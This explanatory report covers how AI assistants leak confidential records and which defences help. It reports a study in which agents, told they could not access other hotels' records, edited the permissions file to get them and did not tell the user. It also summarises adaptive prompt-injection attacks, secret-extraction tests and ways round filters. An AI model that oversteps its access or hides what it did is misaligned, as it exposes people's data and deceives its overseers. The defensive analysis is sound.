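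How much of the assessment to repeat depends on the change. After a model update, the security team can rerun its old tests to check whether anything has got worse, then add new attacks, since the supplier may have trained the model on the familiar ones. When the hospital adds a connector, the team needs to go back to the inventory. For example, if the hospital lets the assistant send its reminders instead of having the coordinator copy them, it has added a way for data to leave that the old tests did not cover.

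## Which controls reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

The most dependable controls limit which records an assistant can read and where it can send them, because ordinary software enforces those limits whatever the model does. Controls that rely on a model's judgement make attacks fail more often, but in tests persistent attackers have got past most of them. A control can cost money, add work for the user or prevent the assistant from completing some tasks, and the designs with the strongest guarantees have often completed the fewest tasks.

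### Controls that rely on a model's judgement

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it examples of planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This protection comes with the model, so a hospital has nothing to configure. Developers' system cards show rapid improvement, but training does not guarantee that the model will ignore planted instructions, and how well it resists them depends on the examples used in training.

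In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues argue that models can miss reworded attacks because developers often build training examples from a few templates. They tested seven defences on a small open model, including trained models, filters and added instructions. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average. The average rose to 41.8% when the attacker could watch the results and revise the text, but that figure comes from 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them.

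One method trains the model to consider, before each tool call, whether the call serves the user's task. The model can check against the user's request because an attacker can't change it, however they reword the planted text. After this training, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on two small models.

An attacker with enough tries can also succeed against larger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget in the study. Training therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

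An operator can also write a confidentiality instruction, which costs almost nothing. More elaborate versions mark which text comes from outside or repeat the user's request after it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. The researchers broke 12 defences of various kinds, most with a success rate above 90%. They gave the attacker ample computing power, so the results show that someone can break these defences, but not that a stranger emailing a hospital would usually succeed.

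Instructions can also fail suddenly after appearing to work for a long time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented secrets in an operator's instructions and let an automated attacker make ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, no single answer had revealed all three secrets under any of the instruction-based defences. A plain rule against revealing them failed in round 49, after about 490 attempts, and a version with the rule at both ends of the instructions lasted until round 277. A hospital that stopped testing after 250 attempts would have greatly overestimated these defences.

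Filters add a second check. An input filter, often a smaller language model, looks for attacks in text before the assistant reads it, while an output filter checks the assistant's reply before it is sent. Their quality varies widely. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested several defences against the same adaptive attack on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with no defence, 52.7% with one input filter, 16.6% with another, and 16.0% against a version of the model trained to resist injection. But the better filter let through 36.0% of attacks when the researchers paired it with a different model, so a hospital can't assume that a filter will perform as well with its own assistant.

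Retries weaken defences against jailbreaks too. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, depending on the defence and model, once the attacker could try again.

A filter can also block useful work. In one test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with either of two filters, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with one and 40% with the other.

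An output filter can use a fixed rule instead of a model. Deep and colleagues wrote one that blocked any answer containing part of the operator's instructions, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. But they counted a leak only if a secret, the assistant's name or a run of the instructions appeared word for word. The filter checked for much the same thing, so an answer that expressed a secret in another form could have passed both checks. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

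This kind of filter suits passwords because they have an exact form. Participants' records mostly have no exact form, and even a proper reminder has to contain the participant's name.

### Limits on which records the assistant can read

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. This reduces what an attacker can take, but it doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed.

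*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested access controls on 2,000 generated requests, 1,093 of them attacks. A policy engine outside the agent, which added several software checks to ordinary access rules based on job role, stopped 6.2 percentage points more attacks than those rules alone. Most of the gain came from one check, which confined each requester to their own organisation's data. When the ordinary rules already included that check, the rest of the policy added 2.3 points and wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. The researchers designed each kind of attack to trigger a particular control, so the percentages are a poor forecast of results against real attacks. They do suggest that a hospital should make sure requesters can reach only their own organisation's data before it buys a more complex policy engine.

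The simple rule works only if the model can't influence it. The experiment by Baig and colleagues, in which agents reached other customers' records in 26 of 41 trials, was part of a larger comparison with 373 trials and eight model configurations. The setting was a hotel-management service, and each agent was working for one hotel under an account that covered three. The researchers built three versions of the same tool:

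- In the first, the agent named a hotel, and the server checked that the account covered it.
- In the second, the tool had no field for a hotel, and the server took the hotel from the session.
- The third worked like the first, with an added instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

Given a plausible business reason, Claude retrieved another hotel's records in all 18 trials without the added instruction and in none of the 18 trials with it. Three GPT-5.6 models refused with or without it. The instruction worked better here than confidentiality instructions have elsewhere, but nobody in this test adapted the request to defeat it. The 33 trials with the instruction rule out only failure rates above 10%.

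Removing the field meant that the agent could no longer specify another hotel in its requests. The tool never served another hotel's data in the 56 trials with the same business reason. In 12 of those trials, however, the agent got the data by altering or replacing the file that recorded which hotel the session belonged to, and did not tell the user. Eleven of the 12 involved Gemini and one involved an earlier GPT model.

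The test system kept the permissions file where the agent could edit it. The real service gets the permitted hotels from a credential that the identity system signs, and it refused all seven kinds of missing, forged or altered credential that the researchers tried. A hospital should therefore check that the model can't choose whose records to request or change its own permissions.

The next decision is where to enforce the limit. The hotel service uses a single module that adds the customer restriction to every query, so a programmer who forgets the restriction gets an error. But code that bypasses the module can still read every customer's data. Enforcement in the database is stronger because the assistant's account can query only views, which are versions of the tables limited to the permitted customers. Any query to the tables themselves returns an error. Baig and colleagues had tested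 database enforcement only on a local copy, because changing the live database required formal approval.

The restriction also has to cover linked tables. In one pair of tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record created by another hotel, so a filter on the first table alone would have exposed guests' names and contact details. In a clinical trial, a filter on the list of participants would also have to cover their laboratory results and letters.

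Database checks can be slow if programmers write them badly. One way of testing whether a row belonged to a permitted customer took 5.8 seconds, while an equivalent query took 0.1 seconds. In the module the service uses, the typical query time rose from 1.1 seconds for an account covering ten customers to 10.0 seconds for one covering 15, because the database switched to a less suitable index. The query form used in the stronger version took 1.5 seconds for 20 customers, so better security would also have been faster, at least in this system.

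These checks confine an assistant to what its account may read, which can still be far more than the task needs. Short-lived permissions reduce this excess access by expiring when the task ends. In a prototype by Ali and colleagues, signed credentials stopped every attack that used a forged credential or one taken from another request. But the credentials never expired and the system kept no list of used ones, so it would have accepted an exact repeat of an earlier request. The researchers suggest short-lived credentials as one remedy but did not test them. Expiry would do little against an injection that takes effect during the task, when the permission is still valid.

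### Limits on where data can go

Anthropic lets Claude's web-reading tool open only exact addresses that the user has typed or that Claude's search tool has returned. The tool therefore won't open an address that the model has made up to include private data, even if planted text causes the model to try. The flaw that Willison described was a gap in this restriction, which Anthropic has closed.

The restriction blocks few of the pages users want, since they have named or searched for most of them. It doesn't stop search terms from going to a search company. Developers can further limit the tool to a list of approved websites, though the attacks on Agentforce and Claude Cowork got past such lists.

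A similar rule can apply to messages and payments. Ali and colleagues built a gateway that blocks any recipient, account or web address that doesn't appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. Risky actions, such as deleting a file, also need a matching word in the request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the gateway blocked 88.9% of the planted goals that would have changed or sent something and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The test replayed prepared actions, so it doesn't show whether a live agent would have found another route after a refusal. The gateway also checks the recipient but not the content, so it would let an assistant send one participant's history to the wrong colleague.

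### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In an ordinary agent, the same model reads outside text and decides what to do next. Several newer designs split these jobs between models. The best known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe in detail. Suppose the trial coordinator asks for a clinic's new address to be taken from its latest email and added to next week's reminders. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

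1. A privileged model reads the coordinator's request, but not the email, and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees it.
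5. Before each tool call, a fixed rule checks those records and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it could not add a step that reads the other participants' entries, because the program already exists. Fixing the program in advance also makes CaMeL rigid. If the coordinator asks the assistant to follow the instructions in the clinic's email, the privileged model can't write the program, because it has no access to the email's contents.

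Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from it. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. The readers of combined data are the people who may read every part:

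{coordinator, nurse, statistician} ∩ {coordinator, nurse, family doctor} = {coordinator, nurse}

FIDES then applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. To stop one email from making everything untrusted, FIDES hides outside text in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading the text, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether the email proposes a meeting. The planner may also open the variable, but the rules then block most consequential actions.

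In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. But FIDES also completed fewer tasks. Without any attack, it completed 41% to 59%, depending on the type of work, compared with 70% to 98.8% for the basic agent. Some of this loss should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model instead of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. But the rules blocked some other tasks by design, such as banking tasks in which the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

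*Trident* (2026), published in November, addresses tasks in which outside text has to influence the plan. The design uses three models and a monitor:

1. A policy model reads the user's request, the administrator's rules and the list of tools. It writes the permissions for the task before the agent reads any untrusted text.
2. A planning model proposes one action at a time and never sees untrusted text.
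3. A data model, which has no permissions, reads the text and answers the planner's questions. The planner sees an answer only if it comes from a fixed set, such as yes or no. Everything else stays sealed, and the planner gets a placeholder.
4. The monitor, which is ordinary software, checks each action against the permissions. If an action is outside the task's permissions but within the administrator's rules, the monitor asks the user.

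The monitor also measures how much the outside text can influence the plan. A choice from *k* possible answers counts as log₂ *k* bits. Suppose the planner asks whether an email requests a new visit time, and which of the 12 participants it concerns, if any. The first question counts as 1 bit and the second as log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. The two answers have 2 × 13 = 26 combinations, so the sender can steer the planner onto at most 26 different courses of action. The administrator can limit the total number of bits, and the researchers gave a computer-checked proof that an attacker can never steer the planner onto more courses of action than that limit allows.

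This guarantee can still leave many courses of action open. In the tests, a typical run on complex tasks used at least 24 bits, which allows almost 17 million of them. The researchers had set the limits too high to take effect, and they credit their results to the sealed text, the permissions and the user's review.

They also compared Trident with the other designs on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which nearly every task depends on the content of outside text. The table shows their results with GPT-4.1 when the user approves every request.

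| System | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.012 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% | $0.034 |
| FIDES without approvals | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.025 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.026 |
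| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.119 |

If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident with any of the four models in the study.

The comparison favours Trident partly because its designers wrote the second benchmark and ran their competitors' systems. FIDES did much worse in this comparison than in Costa and colleagues' own test. The ranking also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while Trident completed 64.4%. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack with no added defence, so a hospital would have seen no benefit from extra protection on that benchmark. On ReplanInject, however, 12.9% of attacks on the unprotected model succeeded.

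Trident's extra cost is small. At 10,000 tasks a year, the difference between $0.119 and $0.012 per task comes to about $1,070. The delay may bother users more, since a ReplanInject run took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. Administrators also have to write Trident's general rules. For CaMeL, they have to document the format of each tool's output, because the program must handle that output before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this documentation as a modest, one-time job for an organisation.

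If a hospital runs a small model on its own computers to keep records in-house, CaMeL may prevent the assistant from completing many ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. For one model, 68% of the programs it wrote would not run. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because the models kept trying to repair their programs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported a similar increase for GPT-4o, which used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for a typical task.

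Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, uses ordinary software to set the permissions. The model chooses its actions from the user's request before reading anything else, and the software refuses any recipient, amount or destination that the request does not state. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, so most of the loss in usefulness remains.

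A weaker defence can be the better choice when a leak would do little harm. In *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, a lower rate than against the filters, but CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks while the better filter completed 90%. If the task involves genomes, the hospital might do better to have a person do it.

### Leaks that separation does not stop

Costa and colleagues' labels track data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If an assistant books a liver scan only for participants with an abnormal blood test, someone who sees the booking learns something about the result, even though the assistant never sent it. Blocking every such inference would prevent the assistant from doing much after it had read a confidential record.

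Trident has a similar gap, since its guarantee covers the attacker's influence over actions but not confidentiality. For example, if the agent accepts a meeting, the sender learns that the user is free at that time. Planted text can also make a summary misleading without triggering any tool call. In CapLite, a model writes the body of each message freely, so a message sent to the right recipient may still contain the wrong information.

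Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of calls. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no natural way to express rules about a whole task. Their extension checks the program against such rules before it runs. Trident can limit the number and order of calls. Either could still miss the two Eastmoor counts if a user asked for them in separate sessions.

All these designs also trust the user, so they would do nothing about a coordinator who looks up a neighbour.

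### What human approval can and cannot do

Many agents require the user's approval before a consequential action. This can stop an attack that has fooled the model, if the user reads the approval request and notices that something is wrong. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause fatigue and that attackers can manipulate the person approving them.

The number of approval requests is therefore a burden in itself. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose counting the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. Basic information-flow control reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss of completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only when it couldn't show that an action followed the rules. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking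 them, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves effort, but a user who overlooks a planted instruction in the email approves that too.

Trident generated about one approval request per ReplanInject run and one for every two AgentDojo runs. In ReplanInject runs that contained an attack, only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed the attacker's action, and the rest concerned the user's own task. The proportion would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If the coordinator gave the assistant 10,000 tasks a year and half of them led to an approval request, the coordinator would see about 20 requests per working day. If ten of those tasks involved planted text, the coordinator could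 expect less than one malicious request a year among about 5,000, based on Trident's ReplanInject tests, where a user would have seen the attacker's action in 6.7% of attacked runs.

A person who has approved thousands of harmless requests is unlikely to examine the next one closely. The researchers calculate that at most 0.6% of ReplanInject attacks would succeed if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed an attacker's action. But they simulated the users' decisions and did not measure how often a tired coordinator would make that mistake. Approval is a poor substitute for a limit that software can enforce, and is most useful for rare and serious actions, such as sending records outside the hospital for the first time.

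### Reducing the trial assistant's access from 5,000 participants to 12

The coordinator's assistant needs the entries of 12 participants to draft next week's reminders, but it starts with access to all 5,000. The table adds controls one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Control added | Participants within reach | Ways out that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | Search terms and web requests, outside links and images in the chat window, reminders the coordinator copies |
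| A better-trained model, a confidentiality instruction and an input filter | 5,000 | The same |
| A database view with names, contact details and visit times only | 5,000, without medical details | The same |
| A database rule that returns only visits in the next seven days | 12 | The same |
| A permission that expires after 15 minutes | 12, then none | The same |
| No web search, and no outside links or images | 12, then none | Reminders the coordinator copies |
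| A check of each reminder by the coordinator | 12, then none | Reminders with an error that the coordinator misses |

The better model and the filter make an attack less likely to work, but they leave all 5,000 participants exposed if one succeeds. The database rule removes the excess of 4,988 participants. It also stops the assistant from looking up a neighbour who has no visit that week, but the coordinator could still search the database directly.

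The counts cover only the trial database. The inbox may contain messages from any participant, and the assistant doesn't need email to draft reminders, so the hospital should disconnect the inbox during that task. Disconnecting it also removes the outsider's easiest way in. None of the controls in the table would stop the AI supplier from receiving the 12 entries.

The remaining risk is that the coordinator could paste a reminder into a message to the wrong person. This would still be a breach, because the recipient would learn that the participant is in the trial and when their next visit is. The recipient would not learn the diagnosis, because the assistant never had it.

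With this control, the assistant can do much less. If a participant with a visit next month calls to reschedule, the assistant will find nothing, and the coordinator will have to open the database. The hospital could add a second permission that lets the coordinator unlock one named participant for a few minutes, which would raise the number of participants whose records the assistant can reach from 12 to 13. Someone would have to write and maintain each rule like this, and a coordinator who needs too many of them may start pasting records into a personal chatbot instead.

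For reminders alone, the hospital doesn't need CaMeL, FIDES or Trident. A database rule and a few disabled features prevent most of the leakage with little loss of function. Separate planning is easier to justify if the coordinator wants the assistant to read participants' emails and reschedule their visits, because the assistant would then handle strangers' text and trial records in the same task. The hospital would then have to weigh the tasks that the safer design fails to complete against the time the coordinator would spend handling those emails by hand.

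## Can assistants work inside secure research environments?

An assistant can work inside a trusted research environment if its model runs there too, though some environments forbid this. Researchers in such an environment analyse records on computers cut off from the internet and take away only results that have passed a check, which removes most of the ways data could leave through the trial coordinator's assistant. The check then matters far more, because an assistant that can't send a message can still write participants' entries into a file that a researcher may later ask to take out.

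### How the environment works

Operators of these environments, which the NHS calls secure data environments, have widely adopted the Five Safes framework. The Office for National Statistics published the first version, which had four headings, in 2003. The Department of Health and Social Care's July guidance on genomic data also focuses on the framework, according to BioNews (2026).

| Heading | What the operator has to decide |
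|---|---|
| Safe people | Whether these researchers can be trusted with the data |
| Safe projects | Whether the research is a proper use of the data |
| Safe settings | Whether the computing environment prevents unauthorised access and copying |
| Safe data | Whether de-identification has gone far enough |
| Safe outputs | Whether the results can leave without revealing anything about one person |

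Suppose the Eastmoor study keeps its 1,200 entries in such an environment. A researcher applies with a specific project, and the operator vets both the researcher and the project. The researcher then signs in remotely to a workspace with the de-identified table and analysis software, but no way to copy the table out. After the analysis, the researcher places a chart or table of results in a holding area, often called an airlock. An output checker checks the file for individual entries and for counts small enough to identify someone, then releases it or sends it back.

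Tables of counts need particular care. The UK Biobank oversight committee's report (2026) describes guidance that tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and round counts to a base of at least five. Rounding would have protected the Eastmoor participant with Fabry disease, but only because the counts of nine and eight both happen to round to ten. Counts of eight and seven would have rounded to ten and five, and anyone who knew that the two groups differed by one person could still have worked out the answer.

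### What a language model changes

Vetting for secure research environments is designed for people who have taken the training, work for an institution that has signed an agreement, and can lose access. None of that applies to a model, so the researcher who uses it has to take responsibility for what it does.

Project approval covers a defined question, and an agent that explores the data by itself may stray beyond it. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC, 2026) runs an environment that links long-running population studies to other records. It requires applicants to explain how they will use an AI model and keep the analysis within the project's scope. Researchers who want to add AI models to an approved project must submit a new application, because they need ethical approval for a novel or contentious method.

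An assistant's effect on the security of a research environment depends on where the model runs. Running it on a supplier's servers may expose the data to a new recipient, which running it on the environment's own servers avoids. The assistant's chat history and saved notes also need the same protection as the original data.

De-identified data may also be less safe, because a model applies outside knowledge to every entry it reads. UK Biobank's committee wants a statistical study of re-identification that accounts for the latest AI models.

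The greatest change is in the outputs. An assistant can produce many more tables and files than a person working alone, and someone has to check each one before it leaves the environment. The researcher may also know less about what a file contains because they didn't write the code that made it. A model trained inside the environment can also be an output. The committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' entries to reproduce them.

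### No assistant, a local model or a contracted one

| | No assistant | Local model with no internet | Contracted cloud model inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the prompts | Nobody, as there are none | The environment's operator | The operator and perhaps the cloud provider |
| Main cost | Researchers' time | Servers, and checking the model's work | The contract, and confirming that the provider keeps to it |
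| Main remaining risk | Exports by people | Exports by people or through the assistant's files | The same, plus a breach or unexpected logging at the provider |

Going without an assistant is the simplest choice, but preparing data by hand is slow. Next Steps, a British study, has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers wrote thousands of lines of code to turn its raw survey files into a dataset ready for analysis, with 102 derived variables on topics such as education and health.

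In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a team at University College London used that work in RRBench, a test of whether a local model could do the same job. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each agent received a task description and structured details of the input files, such as variable names and labels and the meaning of each code. It then had to clean the survey data and produce the variables. The team compared each agent's results with the human researchers' version, which the agents could not see.

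The strongest models completed up to 87.9% of the tasks, according to the team's article for DARE UK, a programme that develops trusted research environments. That is a good result for models small enough to run locally, but even at that rate about one task in eight failed.

Smaller models were much more likely to make "silent" errors, in which the code runs and looks correct but produces wrong values. For example, a program might treat "refused to answer" as an income of zero, and the mistake would carry into every later analysis. The RRBench team could find such errors because they had a human version to compare against. A laboratory preparing a new dataset has no such version, so someone has to check the code and a sample of the results.

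RRBench measured accuracy, not confidentiality, so a high score doesn't show that a model keeps individual entries out of its results. Accuracy and confidentiality are connected, though, since a researcher who accepts code because it runs could miss an unwanted column of participants' data as easily as a miscoded income.

Hardware limits this option. The most powerful open-weight models, such as Kimi-K3, often need expensive computers that most researchers don't have. The team hopes that operators will provide local models within their environments, which makes sense because many projects could share one server. Good documentation might also help, since tasks with many variables or complicated descriptions failed more often.

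A contracted cloud model could be stronger than a local one, and a secure environment can run in the cloud. UK Biobank's platform comes from an American software company and runs on cloud servers in Britain. In principle, a supplier could install a commercial model in the same protected network. The operator would then need to know whether prompts or logs leave that network, whether the supplier's staff can sign in for maintenance, and whether the data agreement allows the supplier to receive the records. A promise not to keep prompts would not be enough, because intruders at hosting providers have stolen requests marked not to be kept. For data preparation like that in RRBench, a local model seems the better first choice because it avoids most of these questions.

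Another arrangement keeps the model away from the entries. If a study's documentation is public, an assistant outside the environment can write code from it, and a researcher can take that code inside and run it on the data. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute recommends OpenSAFELY, which similarly sends researchers' code to the data instead of giving researchers the data. But an assistant outside the environment can't see why its code fails unless someone describes the error, and an error message may quote a participant's entry.

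### What environments permit

UK LLC does not allow the local model. Under its policy of 21 May 2026, researchers may not bring in pre-trained or partly trained models, their weights or related training materials under any circumstances, and they may not take any AI model out. With approval, they may still use AI methods inside the environment, so a project could train a model there from scratch. But they could not use the assistants that did well in RRBench. Andy Boyd, one of the researchers behind that test, works at UK LLC. The policy is under review, and UK LLC expects to allow more as people understand the risks better.

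A complete ban means UK LLC's staff don't have to judge whether a downloaded model contains hidden behaviour, which few organisations could do well. It also means researchers have to do the preparation by hand, although RRBench suggests a model could do most of it.

Other British projects do use large models in secure environments. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, describes two in its AI strategy. PAIR is still building a reusable system for applying language models to clinical records within a secure environment. It aims to help hypertension clinics whose doctors have little time to read those records. Foresight applied an AI model to the de-identified records of 57 million patients inside NHS England's environment.

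By the campaign group medConfidential's account, the Foresight project does little to support the case for assistants in secure research environments. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the project was paused for breaking the rules before its researchers had asked for any output to be checked. The group asks what evidence could have supported the project's public claims of success if no results had left the environment. HDR UK's strategy, which its board approved in December 2025, presents the project as a foundation to build on and does not mention a pause.

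medConfidential doesn't object to testing AI models inside. It argues that researchers can measure a model's clinical safety there and then release what they have learned, without releasing the model. This is stricter than UK Biobank's policy, which allows researchers to share a trained model if they establish that it can't reproduce participants' data. For a language model, the stricter rule seems right for now. A checker can read a finding about which patients benefit from a drug, but can't read several gigabytes of parameters and rule out that they contain somebody's history.

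HDR UK plans to develop AI guidelines with the operators of secure research environments and test them in a few, which may lead to common rules. DARE UK has already supported six projects, involving more than ten environments, that tested new tools for tasks such as training AI models and checking outputs. The projects found that the obstacles to wider use included technology, but lay particularly in governance, policy and coordination.

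### Individual records inside ordinary results

Data can leave a secure research environment in an approved export even if the environment is cut off from the internet. In *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the 287 publications their search returned directly addressed this problem.

Baragilly and colleagues work with PIONEER, an acute care research hub in Birmingham, where staff had found patients' records in files that researchers wanted to export and had removed them before export. To show others what to look for, they recreated three of these cases with 200 invented patients.

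The first was a file of performance figures for an AI algorithm. The researcher had saved it in a format that stores whole objects from the computer's memory, so the file also contained the table of patients used to train the algorithm.

The second file contained a support vector machine, a type of model that sorts cases into groups. Such a model keeps some of its training examples because it needs them to draw the line between the groups, so patients' values sat several layers down in the file. The values had been standardised, which means that each one showed how far a patient was from the average:

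standardised value = (original value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Standardising the values gives little protection because anyone who has the mean and standard deviation can easily reverse it. If the mean pulse is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, a standardised value of 1.5 means a pulse of 80 + 1.5 × 10 = 95. The same researchers had asked to export these summary figures.

The third was a web page report. The software that produced it had embedded spreadsheets of data in the page, and the report also included counts too small to release.

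A careful human checker could miss all of these. A file may contain data that the program usually used to open it doesn't display. Other formats are unreadable without the right software, and even with it, the checker has to know which kinds of model retain their training data. The standard programming tools gave no warning. File size is a useful clue, since a summary table might take up a few kilobytes and a table of thousands of patients more than a megabyte. But the support vector machine was small, so a size check could miss it.

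Software can convert these formats into readable tables only if it recognises them, and it needs updating whenever they change. Baragilly and colleagues therefore advise environments to prefer plain text and, where possible, prohibit exports in binary formats, which people can't read directly. An operator can enforce most of this by refusing certain file types at the airlock, which is more dependable than instructing an assistant to avoid them.

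No assistant was involved in these examples, and the researchers whose files they imitate may not have meant any harm. But an assistant that writes analysis code also chooses how to save the results, and could easily pick one of these formats for convenience. If a researcher has brought in a document or code with planted instructions, those might also influence what the assistant writes. Nobody knows how often any of this happens. PIONEER's staff caught the cases behind the study, which shows that expert checking can work, but there is no way to count the files that other checkers let through.

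### The UK Biobank exports

UK Biobank moved most of its research onto a secure platform in 2024, but in April 2026 it learned that data had still got out. An unnamed researcher emailed on 14 April to report that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered already public summary statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participant-level data. One of the three described records on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes.

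People, not AI assistants, exported these data. In two cases, the project's lead scientist said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The source of the third dataset is still unclear. UK Biobank has had to rely on what the institutions told it, which it can't verify independently. It believes that nobody bought the data, and Alibaba removed the listings. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

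The platform had no effective version of "safe outputs", the last of the Five Safes. It blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied but let researchers download their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' entries. UK Biobank had listed its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs", but that review can't stop a file from leaving the platform. The platform's supplier checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's searches for exposed data missed the listings.

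In April 2025, medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which some users of the platform warned UK Biobank that a malicious user could "trivially export data" from it in several ways. They added that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this.

The board accepted all nine of the oversight committee's recommendations, including a dedicated security team, a review of who gets access, and a check on everything that leaves the platform. The committee also wants researchers to delete the copies they downloaded before 2024, when downloading was standard. About 700 institutions have not confirmed doing so. An airlock cannot protect those copies because they are already outside the platform. Rocher says that UK Biobank data leaked publicly hundreds of times in the year before the report.

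UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. Its chief executive announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first and then a manual check that could handle only a limited number of results (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Researchers were still asking for access in mid-September. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform. UK Biobank also plans to block uploads from untrusted sources (*When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*). If the platform ever allows assistants, this would reduce their exposure to planted text.

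An automated check is due to follow, with an AI system inspecting each file and deciding whether a person needs to look at it. The committee's report gives the date as early 2027 in one place and April to June 2027 in another. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and expects software to be more consistent.

One objection is that finding hidden records takes expert judgement. Baragilly and colleagues, writing about secure environments in general rather than UK Biobank's plan, hold that human judgement is essential for risks that depend on context. The committee expects that an incident like this one should no longer be possible once either kind of check is in place. That is reasonable for a table with half a million rows, but too optimistic for a small model file that contains a few patients' records. UK Biobank could meet much of the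 objection by sending every file in an unfamiliar format to a specialist. It should also test the automated check with hidden synthetic records before relying on it.

Stricter controls also hinder research. Louise Thomas, who studies medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that some image models take months to develop and can't feasibly run on the platform. She said that work will stop without an exemption. She also described doctoral students and other researchers whose projects had stopped during the closure.

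If UK Biobank had allowed assistants on the platform before April, the assistants' files could have left it as freely as the researchers' own. Operators should therefore have a tested output check in place before offering an assistant.
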